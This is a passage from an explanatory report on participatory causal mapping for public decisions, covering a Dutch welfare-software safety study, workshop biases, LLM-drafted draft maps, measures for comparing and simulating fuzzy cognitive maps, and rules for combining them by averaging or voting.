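A larger group might have noticed more of these consequences, particularly if its members had different jobs. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) brought together people from inside and outside a Dutch city government to examine Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules its developers based on the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city was already using Avola and described it in a public register of its algorithms.

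Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organisations. Six joined the mapping sessions, which lasted three hours and were held separately for municipal staff and outsiders. Each session began with a 20-minute example from another welfare system. Participants then received a large printed map that the study's researchers had drafted, mostly from the register, and a worksheet of 11 questions, such as what was missing. They annotated the map alone for 40 minutes and with others for another 40.

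The map's downward arrows showed who controls whom and its upward arrows showed who reports back, so it was not a causal map in the usual sense. The researchers merged the six annotated maps into one and then did a safety analysis themselves. They looked for losses the city should prevent, actions (or failures to act) that could cause them, and conditions that would make those actions more likely.

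| Possible loss | How it could happen | What participants contributed |
|---|---|---|
| An eligible person is refused benefits | The data are out of date, and a caseworker trusts Avola's wrong recommendation | Ombudsman staff raised the outdated data, and a civil society adviser questioned the conditions caseworkers work under |
| Avola's errors persist | The city handles complaints one by one and never notices a pattern | Civil society advisers asked how the city handles complaints and what the error reports contain |
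| People cannot contest a decision | The city publishes too little for an applicant, ombudsman or court to see what went wrong | Both groups of outsiders noted that the register says only that risk assessments took place |

The danger in the first row arises from the outdated data and the caseworkers' situation together, so it shows what a mixed group can add. But the researchers made that connection themselves, and they had also read the city's internal assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, which said errors were so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues are right that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards, but the study can't show how much the workshops contributed and how much the documents did.

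The hazards are also possibilities that nobody observed happening. No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part, so the idea that caseworkers trust the software too much came from other people and earlier research. Because Avola was already in use, the findings could help the city improve its complaints procedure or its register, but they came too late to influence the decision to automate this work.

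### Whether workshops change what people think

Supporters of group model building expect it to produce a good diagram and to help participants understand the problem better and agree more about it. Akkermans and Vennix assessed six projects through case studies in *Clients’ opinions on group model-building*. They found little earlier evidence that the method works beyond anecdotes and consultants' assurances. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) later reviewed 107 cases. But a case without a comparison group can't show whether any benefit came from building a model or from spending a day on the problem with colleagues.

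Failures may also go unreported. Voinov, Jenni and colleagues, in *Tools and methods in participatory modeling*, looked at 180 papers on modelling with stakeholders and found none in which a team had switched from one method to another. They suggest researchers may be reluctant to report what went wrong, although switching is also expensive.

Researchers disagree about how to improve the evidence on group model building. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* warns that the particular circumstances of each field project may bias its results. It therefore reports a controlled comparison of 13 groups that used the method with 13 that had no such support. This addresses the problem, but a study of this size can reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2015), in *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building*, instead want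 research to move from controlled settings to applied ones. They also ask for studies of several cases at once and for more objective measures alongside surveys. In a survey, participants may say they understand the problem better simply because they enjoyed the day.

The city therefore shouldn't count on a workshop to bring tenants' and managers' views closer together, but it could check whether one did with little extra work. Voinov and colleagues suggest comparing diagrams from before and after. The city already has individual maps from the interviews, so it could ask participants to draw new ones alone two weeks after the workshop. It would also need new maps from a few interviewees who did not attend, because maps change between sessions anyway. If the participants' maps converged more than the others' did, the workshop probably had an effect. If the participants agreed only on the map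 they made together, some of that agreement was probably politeness.

### Dominance, conformity and the facilitator

A crew leader is unlikely to admit that his people skip the drying time in front of the manager who renews his contract. The usual remedies for dominance are silent writing, speaking in turn and separate sessions for people with power over each other. The evidence for each is thin. The participants in TNO's pilot said they had all had room to take part, but there were only three, all from the same institute. In the Dutch welfare study, municipal staff and civil society advisers met separately and made clearly different additions. The staff filled in the political bodies above the system, while the advisers added technical questions and ways to complain. Their different jobs could explain this, so it doesn't show that separating them made anyone more candid.

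Separate sessions also have a drawback, because the outsiders could not question the staff in person. The city could hold separate sessions first and then exchange the maps without names, so that the manager responds to a claim about drying times rather than to the person who made it. Meeting more than once also helps. Hovmand notes that someone may sit quietly through one meeting, cautiously watching how the facilitator responds to people, and later become a leader in the group.

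Conformity is harder to spot, because a group that has given in to its first speaker looks like a group that agrees. The main remedy is to record what people think before they hear each other, and to keep that record. In TNO's second workshop, for example, participants' personal top threes included stress, the patient's say in decisions, and the patient's knowledge of the illness, none of which made the joint list. The limit of three may explain this without any conformity, but anyone who saw only the finished board would not know that a participant had ranked these factors so highly.

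Browne and Nabavi designed their prompts partly to counter groupthink and false consensus. In a 45-minute class, 30 postgraduate students wrote 131 causal chains about introducing AI in the workplace and labelled 109 of them as some kind of feedback loop, although the count doesn't show how many labels were right. The chains split almost evenly into better, same and worse, but the worksheet had asked for all three. The students had also just watched the same news video, and there was no comparison group. The experiment therefore shows that people can produce many ideas quickly this way, but not that the method reduces bias. Browne and Nabavi warn that a facilitator who follows up only the most common links could reintroduce groupthink.

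Facilitators influence a group through their questions, as the question about smoking in TNO's pilot suggests, and through the method they bring. Voinov and colleagues conclude that modellers mostly choose methods they already know, which gives modellers an advantage over participants who are new to those methods. The two members of the ombudsman's staff in the welfare study contributed the least to the maps. One called the approach "a completely different way of thinking" from their work, which is about people. The other pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. They might have contributed more if the session had started with one applicant's story.

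The city can limit this influence by having a second person write down every question the facilitator asks, and by using two facilitators with different groups. If a concept comes up only in one facilitator's groups, he may have introduced it, although with a handful of groups that could also be chance. When participants privately mark the arrows at the end of the session, they can reject his additions without an argument. These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but none of the studies here tested them.

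### Starting from a map drafted by a language model

A draft map on the wall may influence people more than anything the facilitator says, because people stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. All the participants who made maps in the Dutch welfare study started from the same draft, so the similarities between their maps can't count as independent agreement. Language models now make such drafts very easy to produce. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose having a model turn stakeholders' descriptions of an environmental planning problem into a simulation before the usual work with stakeholders begins.

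The researchers tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems, pollution of a lake and bidding in an electricity market. The model first lists the parts of the problem, then describes it from several perspectives, combines these descriptions and finally writes the code. The researchers check each step. When the model was given a full description of the market, the first step needed an average of 0.8 corrections over four runs. With a brief description, closer to what a tenant might say in an interview, it needed 4.5. In one run, the first draft left out how the electricity producers behave and the penalty for delivering too little power. The researchers could spot such gaps because they had a finished description to compare the draft with, which the city would not have.

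For the lake, the model also inferred an objective that the description had not stated, which was to maximise economic benefits over time while avoiding ecological failure. When the researchers asked for the perspective of the "local community", it described industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from polluting activities. That description may not fit people who drink from the lake or swim in it. Pei and colleagues see the model's ability to fill gaps as a strength, because it can suggest perspectives that a team has overlooked. That is plausible, but a draft that already includes an objective could settle the question the workshop is supposed to leave open.

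Pei and colleagues discuss unreliable long reasoning, sensitivity to prompts, poor reproducibility and faulty code, but not anchoring, and whether such drafts anchor a group still needs testing. The city could test this by giving half its groups a draft at the start and the other half the same draft after the linking step. It would then count how many concepts each group added to the draft and how many of the draft's links it rejected. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to show the draft after the linking step. Participants can still use it to check for things they have missed, and by then they have their own map to compare it with.

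## Comparing maps

The tenant and the manager drew their maps with the same four concepts, so an analyst can compare the maps link by link. Other participants will use their own words. If one tenant writes "damp", her neighbour writes "black stuff on the walls" and a surveyor writes "moisture ingress", somebody has to decide how many concepts these terms represent before comparing the maps.

### Matching concepts

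People who describe the same subject may use the same words for different things, or different words for the same thing. *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, by Shaw and Gaines, lists the four possible combinations of shared or differing words and meanings among experts whose knowledge goes into a computer system. The examples below apply these combinations to the repair service.

| Words | Meaning | Example | Likely mistake |
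|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Trust in the department" | None |
| Same | Different | "Finished job": a closed work order to the manager, a dry wall to the tenant | Merging them, which creates agreement |
| Different | Same | "Damp" and "moisture ingress" | Keeping them apart, which hides agreement |
| Different | Different | "Who has a key" and "cost per job" | None, unless the analyst forces a match |

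Suppose the manager and the tenant both draw a positive arrow from "finished jobs" to trust, but the manager means closed work orders and the tenant means repairs that leave the walls dry. If the analyst merges the two concepts, the manager and the tenant appear to agree, even though the number of closed orders can rise while the walls stay wet.

Merging concepts can also create a conflict. The tenant and the manager put opposite signs on the link from speed to lasting quality because she is thinking of hurried work and he is thinking of long waits. If the facilitator split speed into "early arrival" and "fast work", she might draw a minus from fast work and he might draw a plus from early arrival, and both could be right. When an analyst matches concepts with opposite wording, such as "cold" and "warmth", he has to reverse the sign of every link to one of them.

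Two people should do the matching separately and compare their results before discussing them. They should measure agreement only over the pairs that at least one of them matched, as when comparing two versions of a map drawn by the same person. The automatic similarity scores for machine-made maps tracked human judgement poorly, so software can't yet do the matching.

*The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring* (Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann, 2022) compares two maps about the regeneration of Thamesmead, a London district with much social housing. Four staff of the local housing association drew one map, and four people from local government, a water company, an environmental NGO and the Environment Agency drew the other. Three coders separately sorted every concept into themes, then discussed their differences until they had resolved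 them all. Their disciplines had affected how finely they first divided subjects such as water and social life. The city should therefore pick coders with different backgrounds, since two housing officers might make the same mistake.

Themes are coarser than matched concepts, but they give a quick picture of what each group pays attention to. The housing association's map had 23 concepts about governance, and the other group's had one, "funding". The researchers showed their comparison to 12 participants, who discussed which connections surprised them. For the repair maps, participants should also check the matches. The facilitator could ask the manager, "If the order is closed and the wall is still wet, is the job finished?"

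### Density and centrality

Once the concepts match, the simplest way to compare the maps is by their structure. One measure is density, the number of links divided by the number possible. Four concepts have 12 possible directed links, so the tenant's density is 4/12, or 0.33, and the manager's is 3/12, or 0.25. This difference means very little because the tenant's map has only one more link.

Density also falls as maps grow. A map with 10 concepts and 20 links has a density of 0.22, while one with 40 concepts and 80 links has a density of 0.05, although both have two links per concept. The maps from Tuzla Lake had about 25 concepts each and an average density of 0.05. Links per concept is usually a fairer measure when participants' maps differ in size.

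A concept's centrality is the sum of the absolute weights of all its incoming and outgoing links. In the tenant's map, lasting quality has a centrality of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8.

| Concept | Tenant | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lasting quality | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Health | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Quality is the most central concept in the tenant's map, and speed is the most central in the manager's. This difference is more informative than the maps' density. In her map, quality affects both health and trust, but in his it affects nothing. A manager who holds that view has little reason to ask for data on how long repairs last.

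Centrality doesn't measure how much people care, however. Health is the least central concept in the tenant's map, though she gave it a value of 10. In Thamesmead, the two groups chose residents' use of parks and waterways for further modelling, but that concept had only medium centrality in the housing association's map.

Other indices can have misleading names. Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues define a map's complexity as the number of concepts with only incoming arrows divided by the number with only outgoing arrows. The manager's map scores 3 on this measure and the tenant's scores 2, even though the manager's map has fewer links and no chain longer than one arrow.

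### Distance

A distance measure adds up the differences between two maps and divides the total by the largest total possible. Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed such measures to compare individuals and track how one person's beliefs change. They wanted to give qualitative analysis a more objective basis, not to replace it. Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, refined the approach and argued that systematic comparison requires systematic elicitation. If one facilitator asks about every pair of concepts and another lets people draw freely, the distance between the resulting maps will partly reflect the difference in method.

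For two maps with the same n concepts, weights from −1 to 1 and no arrows from a concept to itself, a common version of the formula is:

distance = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ| / 2n(n − 1)

Here aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the two people's weights for the link from concept i to concept j. Weights range from −1 to 1, so two people can differ by at most 2 on any link. Four concepts have 12 possible links, so the maximum total difference is 2 × 12 = 24.

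| Link | Tenant | Manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to quality | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Speed to trust | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Speed to health | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quality to trust | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quality to health | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Other seven links | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

The distance is 2.9/24, or 0.12, on a scale from 0 (identical maps) to 1. It is this low partly because seven of the 12 possible links are absent from both maps. If the analyst counts only the five links that at least one person drew, the distance is 2.9/10, or 0.29. About two-thirds of the total difference (1.9 of 2.9) comes from links that only one person drew, and the other person may have left some of these out only because nobody asked about them.

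Matching also affects the result. If the facilitator split speed into early arrival and fast work, and both people attributed speed's effects on trust and health to early arrival, the differences would still add up to 2.9. But the maximum total difference for five concepts is 40, so the distance would fall to 0.07 even though neither person's beliefs had changed.

A sign reversal deserves more attention than its numerical size would imply. The difference between −0.5 and +0.5 is 1.0, the same as between no link and the strongest possible one, but only the first is a contradiction. *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?* (Schaffernicht and Groesser, 2009) describes an optional penalty for opposite signs in Markóczy and Goldberg's formula. Setting the penalty to 1 raises the total in the repair case to 3.9, but it also raises the maximum to 36, so the distance falls to 0.11. Listing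 the reversed links separately is simpler.

Schaffernicht and Groesser compared two textbook diagrams of a growing company, one with 8 concepts and the other with 13, and got a distance of about 0.11. Yet the diagrams shared only three links, which made up 27% of the links in one and 18% in the other. Both still contained the same four feedback loops, in differing detail, so the researchers considered their loop structure almost the same. The distance formula ignores loops. If the city used it to compare a tenant's map with the workshop map, a missing arrow that broke the loop from the queue to hurried work and back would hardly change the distance.

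### Prediction

The city mainly wants to know what each person expects to happen if it rewards speed. The effect of speed on health was −0.4 in the tenant's map and +0.6 in the manager's. The two people therefore expect opposite effects, which the distance of 0.12 between their maps does not show.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a crew leader draws only two arrows, one showing that speed lowers trust by 0.5 because crews turn up at short notice, and the other showing that speed lowers health by 0.4 because hurried crews leave dust and fumes behind. His map gives the same prediction for health as the tenant's. But the differences between their maps add up to 3.2, so his map is further from hers (0.13) than the manager's is.

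The analyst can find out which links produce a disagreement by copying them from one map to another. Adding the manager's direct link from speed to health to the tenant's map changes her prediction from −0.4 to +0.2. Replacing the manager's link from speed to quality with the tenant's two links through quality lowers his prediction only from +0.6 to +0.2. The tenant and the manager disagree about whether fast repairs last, but the sign of her prediction also depends on the direct link from speed to health, which she did not draw. The facilitator should therefore ask her whether families benefit from spending less time with damp and broken heating. The size of the +0.2 has no meaning, because it mixes her weights with the manager's.

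### Simulating a map

Multiplying along paths stops working once arrows lead back to their starting point, because a path can then go round for ever. An analyst can simulate such a map instead, updating every concept in steps:

C_j(t + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ C_i(t) × e_ij)

Here C_j(t) is the level of concept j at step t, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the weights e_ij come from the map's matrix. The function Φ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) describes three ways a run can end. The levels can stop changing (a fixed point), repeat the same sequence (a limit cycle), or keep changing without repeating (chaos).

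The starting levels of a map's concepts can determine how a run ends. Adigun and colleagues created seven artificial experts by randomly altering a 13-concept map of stroke risk. Five of the resulting maps could end in more than one way, depending on the starting levels. A fair comparison of two people's maps therefore requires running both from the same starting levels.

To simulate faster repairs, the analyst holds speed at 1 throughout one run and at 0 throughout another, then subtracts the final level of health in the second run from that in the first. He must also choose Φ. A threshold function gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A logistic function, Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), rises gradually, and λ sets how steep it is. The repair maps give these changes in health:

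| Method | Tenant | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying along paths | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Threshold | 0 | +1 |
| Logistic, λ = 1 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Logistic, λ = 10 | −0.47 | +0.50 |

The choice of function changes how the harm the tenant expects compares with the benefit the manager expects, even though their beliefs stay the same. With the threshold function, the harm disappears because health is already at 0 and can't go lower. With the gentle logistic function, the harm is about a sixth of the benefit. With the steep one, the two are almost equal.

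Φ can also determine whether a cycle appears. In a small invented map, new faults lengthen the queue (+0.5), a longer queue leads to hurried work (+1), and hurried work shortens the queue (−1). With new faults held at 1, the threshold function produces a four-step cycle in which the queue grows, crews hurry, the queue shrinks and crews slow down again. The gentle logistic function produces a fixed point, with the queue at about 0.47 and hurried work at about 0.62. The steps don't represent a set length of time, such as a week.

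In *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems*, Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues (2016) analysed a map of what a bio-based economy in England's Humber region would depend on. Thirteen people from industry, local authorities and NGOs had made the map. The team simulated it with a linear and an S-shaped function, and the choice of function often affected the output more than changes to the map did, so they turned to methods that use only the map's structure. Five concepts, including jobs and competitiveness, still ranked near the top with both functions.

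The city should choose one Φ for everybody before seeing any results, repeat the runs with a second Φ, and report only the differences that appear with both. In the repair case, the manager expects better health under every method, while the tenant never does. Only some of the simulations show her expecting harm, but the city can ask her whether she does.

### Two groups at Tuzla Lake

Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues used simulation to compare the maps of 34 villagers and local decision-makers with those of ten officials from government and NGOs. They added the members' maps together to make one map for each group. Both groups most often mentioned livelihood, agriculture and animal husbandry, and both thought that agriculture raised livelihoods and hunting reduced wildlife. But when the researchers simulated a future in which nobody managed the lake, the two maps gave opposite results for several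 concepts.

| Concept | Local people's map | Officials' map |
|---|---|---|
| Livelihood | Increases | Increases |
| Tourism | Increases | Increases |
| Animal husbandry | Decreases | Increases |
| Birds | Decrease | Increase |
| Hunting | Increases | Decreases |
| Drainage of the lake | Increases | Decreases |

These results depend a good deal on how the researchers interpreted the output. They used a logistic function with λ = 10 and counted a final level above 0.5 as an increase. In the local people's map, ecosystem balance, biodiversity and conservation settled at 0.5, which the researchers interpreted as no change. But the function gives 0.5 whenever the incoming effects add up to zero, including when nobody has drawn an arrow to the concept. Local people may therefore have hardly discussed the subject, rather than predicted that it would stay the same.

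The groups' views on draining the lake are easier to interpret, because they appear directly in the links. Drainage increases livelihood in the local people's map, while agriculture harms the ecosystem and its birds in the officials' map. Both beliefs could be true, since draining the lake for farmland could raise incomes and also drive away birds. The groups may disagree about how much birds matter compared with income, but a causal map can't show that kind of disagreement.

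### Why people disagree about AI risk

Disagreements about AI itself raise the same question of whether people differ over causes, values or something else. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and early 2026. Language models listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that guests had left unsaid. These made up 42.5% of the evaluations but only about 9% of the facts.

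For each topic, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed and set aside any clash that would disappear once another was settled. The remaining clashes are the roots of the disagreement. The figures in brackets show each kind of premise's share of the premises, which would equal its share of the roots if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

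| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose conclusions conflict | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Causal beliefs | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |

On all three topics, causal claims made up a larger share of the speakers' clashes than of their premises, and factual claims made up a much smaller share. Most optimists and pessimists about human relationships did not contradict each other at all. Koçak and colleagues argue that values and definitions play a larger part in that debate, such as whether a bond with an AI companion counts as real. Evaluations did make up 33% of the clashes on this topic, compared with 26% of the premises, but there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and the difference could be due to chance.

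The method can separate disagreements about causes from disagreements about values. Two of the speakers, OpenAI head Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will adjust without government help. They also differ on two questions of value, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. The city could sort the differences between its own maps in the same way, because a dispute over how often damp comes back needs a different response from a dispute over what counts as a finished job.

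The evidence is stronger for the method's first step than for the later ones. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against model-written summaries and did not check which premises conflicted. The models may also have missed values that speakers took for granted. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover many unstated evaluations, and that opposing experts who spent months in direct discussion for an earlier project also differed mainly over causes and forecasts. But both groups were mostly experts. People who stand to lose their jobs, or tenants who live with the damp, might disagree with experts about values more often.

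## Combining maps into a group account

By this stage the city may have forty maps and a list of the places where they conflict. Its data team would probably still want a single map, which is easier to simulate and to build a system around. Averaging the maps is the quickest way to get one, but it can remove a link that every participant believes in.

### Averaging the matrices

People rarely draw the same concepts, so their matrices differ in size. The analyst lists every concept that appears in any map, and gives each person's matrix a row and a column of zeros for each concept that person left out. He then multiplies each matrix by a weight and adds them all up:

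E = Σₖ wₖ Ẽₖ

Here Ẽₖ is person k's enlarged matrix, and the weights wₖ are never negative and add up to 1. Equal weights give an ordinary average. The tenant and the manager used the same four concepts, so their matrices need no extra rows.

| Link | Tenant | Manager | Average, with missing links as 0 | Average of those who drew the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to quality | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
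| Speed to trust | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Speed to health | none | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Quality to health | +0.8 | none | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Quality to trust | +0.5 | none | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Predicted effect of speed on health | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

Both people think that speed substantially affects how long repairs last, but their weights cancel when averaged, so a reader of the averaged map would conclude that the group sees no connection. The tenant's whole argument about health depended on that link. Without it, the averaged map predicts that faster repairs improve health by 0.3, while the two people's own predictions average only +0.1. The figures differ because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. The tenant's path through quality has an effect of −0.4, and averaging the predictions keeps half of it (−0.2), while averaging the links first removes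 it.

The weights can change the sign of the predicted effect on health. If the tenant's weight is w and the manager's is 1 − w, the averaged map predicts an effect of 0.6 − 0.2w − 0.8w², which is negative when w is above 75%. The average of their predictions is 0.6 − w, which is negative when w is above 60%. If the tenant's weight is 70%, the city would conclude that speed helps health if it averaged the maps, but that speed harms health if it averaged the predictions. Whoever chooses the weights and the method therefore has a good deal of power over the result.

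Merged maps that contain loops can also behave in ways that none of the original maps did. When Panda and colleagues averaged two maps that language models had drawn from the Kissinger essay, the combined map kept some of the dominant map's stable patterns but also produced new patterns. They regard this as a better approximation of the system the essay describes. That may be true, but the city would have little basis for telling its housing committee that tenants expect something that appeared only after an analyst merged their maps.

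### Links that someone left out

The last two columns of the table differ in how they treat a missing link. If the analyst enters 0, he assumes that the tenant thinks speed has no direct effect on health. If he averages only over the people who drew the link, he assumes that she would have agreed with them. The second assumption doubles the prediction from +0.3 to +0.6, although nobody has asked the tenant about the link.

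Either assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the neighbour's map includes a fifth concept, choice of appointment, with a link of −1 from speed. The analyst adds a row and a column of zeros to the other two maps, so the average link is −0.33. But the manager and the tenant had also told the city earlier that rewarding speed would take away tenants' choice of appointment. They left the concept out of their maps because they don't care much about it. Averaging only the maps that include the link would have given the right value, −1.

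Averaging a link's weight over only the people who drew it can cause the opposite mistake. If one person in forty draws an eccentric link with a weight of 0.8, the group map shows it at 0.8, as if the whole group believed it. Counting everyone else as zero reduces the weight to 0.02.

The city can fix this by going back to the participants. It can't ask forty people about every possible link, but it only needs to ask about those on a path from something it might change, such as speed, to something people want for its own sake, such as health. It should then publish the answers next to the average. In this invented tally of 12 participants, every weight has a magnitude of 0.5.

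| Link | Raises | Lowers | No effect | Not asked | Average of those asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to quality | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed to rent arrears | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality to health | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | +0.42 |

The first two links have the same average, but the group is evenly split about one and unanimous about the other. The third figure is less reliable than it looks because half the group never answered the question.

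### Voting on links

An average combines the questions of whether one thing affects another and how much. The group could vote on whether a link exists before anyone calculates its strength. The tenant and the manager would both vote that speed affects lasting quality, so the link would stay in the group's map with a note that they disagree about its sign.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, showed that voting also has problems. They consider maps in which each person says, for every pair of variables, whether one directly affects the other. The arrows have no weights or signs, and no person's arrows form a loop. They state four conditions that a rule for combining such maps might be expected to meet, and prove that no rule can meet all four if there are three or more variables.

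| Condition | What it requires | How a group could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of loop-free maps | Use the rule only where people already agree on something, such as the order of events |
| Acyclicity | The group's map has no loops | Accept loops |
| Unbiasedness | The verdict on a link depends only on people's verdicts on that link, and the rule does not favour yes or no | Require a large majority, vote in a fixed order, or look for the closest compromise |
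| Non-dictatorship | No one person's map always becomes the group's map | Let a trusted expert draw the arrows |

In their example, an aid agency asks three experts about famine. One thinks that crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict. Another thinks that famine affects conflict, which affects yields. The third thinks that conflict affects yields, which affect famine. Two of the three experts accept each link, so a majority vote produces a loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields. None of the experts believes in that loop, since each rejects one of its links.

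Bradley and colleagues consider accepting loops a major departure from the usual view of causation. The city can accept them more easily, because fuzzy cognitive maps allow feedback and the workshop found a real loop in the repair queue. But it still has to find out whether a given loop is real or only results from the vote. In the workshop, the tenant, the scheduler and the crew leader each supplied a link that the others had not known about, and nobody rejected any of the links. When a loop appears in a merged map, the facilitator should ask people who did not draw one of its links whether they think that link is wrong or had never thought of it.

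Voting also cannot produce a loop, whatever the threshold, if everyone accepts the same order of events and accepts that causes come before their effects. The city could set such an order for the queue by dating the concepts, so that a long queue this week leads to hurried work next week and to returning faults the week after.

A high threshold also rules out loops, but it may remove most of the links from the group's map. With m concepts, each link needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the participants to guarantee that no loop appears. Eight participants with four concepts would need seven votes for each link, and with twenty concepts they would have to be unanimous. A reader could mistake the missing links for a belief that most of the concepts are unrelated.

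The remaining voting rules consider several links together. The group can vote on one link at a time and skip any that would complete a loop. In the famine example, if the experts first accept that yields affect famine and that famine affects conflict, they can no longer accept that conflict affects yields, although two of them believe it. A different order would have excluded a different link, so whoever chooses the order can influence the map. Alternatively, the analyst can look for the loop-free map that differs from people's own maps on the fewest links in total. In this example, the three experts' own maps tie, and someone would have to choose between them.

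Any rule that treats each link separately can also lose an effect that everybody expects. Suppose the tenant thinks faster repairs harm health because mould comes back, the crew leader blames dust, and a third person blames the stress of sudden visits. All three expect harm, but each link has only one vote, so a majority map would be empty. Bradley and colleagues describe this problem but don't offer a solution. As a practical fix, the facilitator can also ask everyone about the overall effect and record the answers separately from the map.

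### Numbers after arrows

Bradley and colleagues came to their voting problem through the problem that averaging group members' probabilities can destroy a causal judgement they all share. There is a good formal argument for averaging, since it is essentially the only method in which the group's probability for an event depends only on the probability each member gives that event, and in which the group rules out whatever all its members rule out.

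Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each a 20% chance, and so a 4% chance of both. The other gives each an 80% chance, and so a 64% chance of both. Averaging their estimates gives 50% for drought, 50% for instability and 34% for both. If the two were independent, the last figure would be 25%, so the averages imply a connection that both experts deny. The same arithmetic separated +0.3 from +0.1 in the repair case.

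Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1984 that many other ways of combining probabilities have this defect, and concluded that groups should not try to preserve such agreements. Bradley and colleagues disagree where the agreement rests on a shared view of causes. They propose that the group first settle which arrows exist and then combine numbers only for those arrows. Their famine example has four variables, each of which can be high or low. Once the arrows are settled, an expert has to supply 9 probabilities instead of 15, and these are easier to estimate, such as the chance of a good harvest when there is little rain.

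Working in this order also lets the weight given to each person vary from link to link. The city might rely mostly on tenants and crews for what happens to a quick repair after six months, and on a doctor for how damp affects asthma. Averaging whole matrices doesn't allow this, because it gives each person the same weight on every link.

Someone who voted against an arrow may still have to give a number for it, and it isn't clear what that number should mean. If the group's map has a direct arrow from repair speed to health and the tenant rejects it, she could say how healthy she expects people to be in places with fast repairs, what would happen to health if the city made repairs faster, or what she would expect if the group's map were right. These may be three different numbers, and Bradley and colleagues leave open how to obtain the third. The facilitator should at least ask everyone the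 same question. Asking what would happen if the city made repairs faster seems best, because the city is planning to change something.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even a unanimous group may not agree on much. Suppose a city is considering an app for claiming benefits. An adviser to claimants wants more people to claim and expects the app to help them do so. A budget officer wants fewer claims and expects the app to put people off. In the formula for support introduced earlier, which multiplies values by expected effects, their views look like this:

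| | Value of more claims | Expected effect of the app on claims | Support for the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +10 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Budget officer | −10 | −0.5 | +5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +5 |

A survey would show full support. But the app can't both raise and lower the number of claims, so at least one of them will be disappointed. If they learned what the app would do, they would no longer agree.

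The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity and used it to criticise the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that a preference does not by itself give an outside observer any reason to act. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and if those conflict, the shared preference adds nothing. The adviser and the budget officer may each have thought carefully, and the problem is only that their reasons differ.

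One objection is that a city should not overrule people who all want the same thing. Mongin partly accepts this for politics. He separates the Pareto principle, which is about preferences, from the democratic idea that citizens' decisions are binding because citizens made them. If an elected council votes unanimously for the app, it has decided to have it, whatever its members' reasons. But participants in an interview or workshop have usually not been asked to decide anything. They have supplied information about what they want and expect, and most of it is lost if the city only counts who favours the app.

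This is the main argument for combining beliefs and values separately. In the example, the combined values and the combined expected effect are both 0, so the app gets no support, although both people reported +5. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* shows that when people's beliefs differ, averaging beliefs and values separately conflicts with the ordinary Pareto principle. It is equivalent to a weaker version, called belief-proof, in which unanimity counts only with respect to beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

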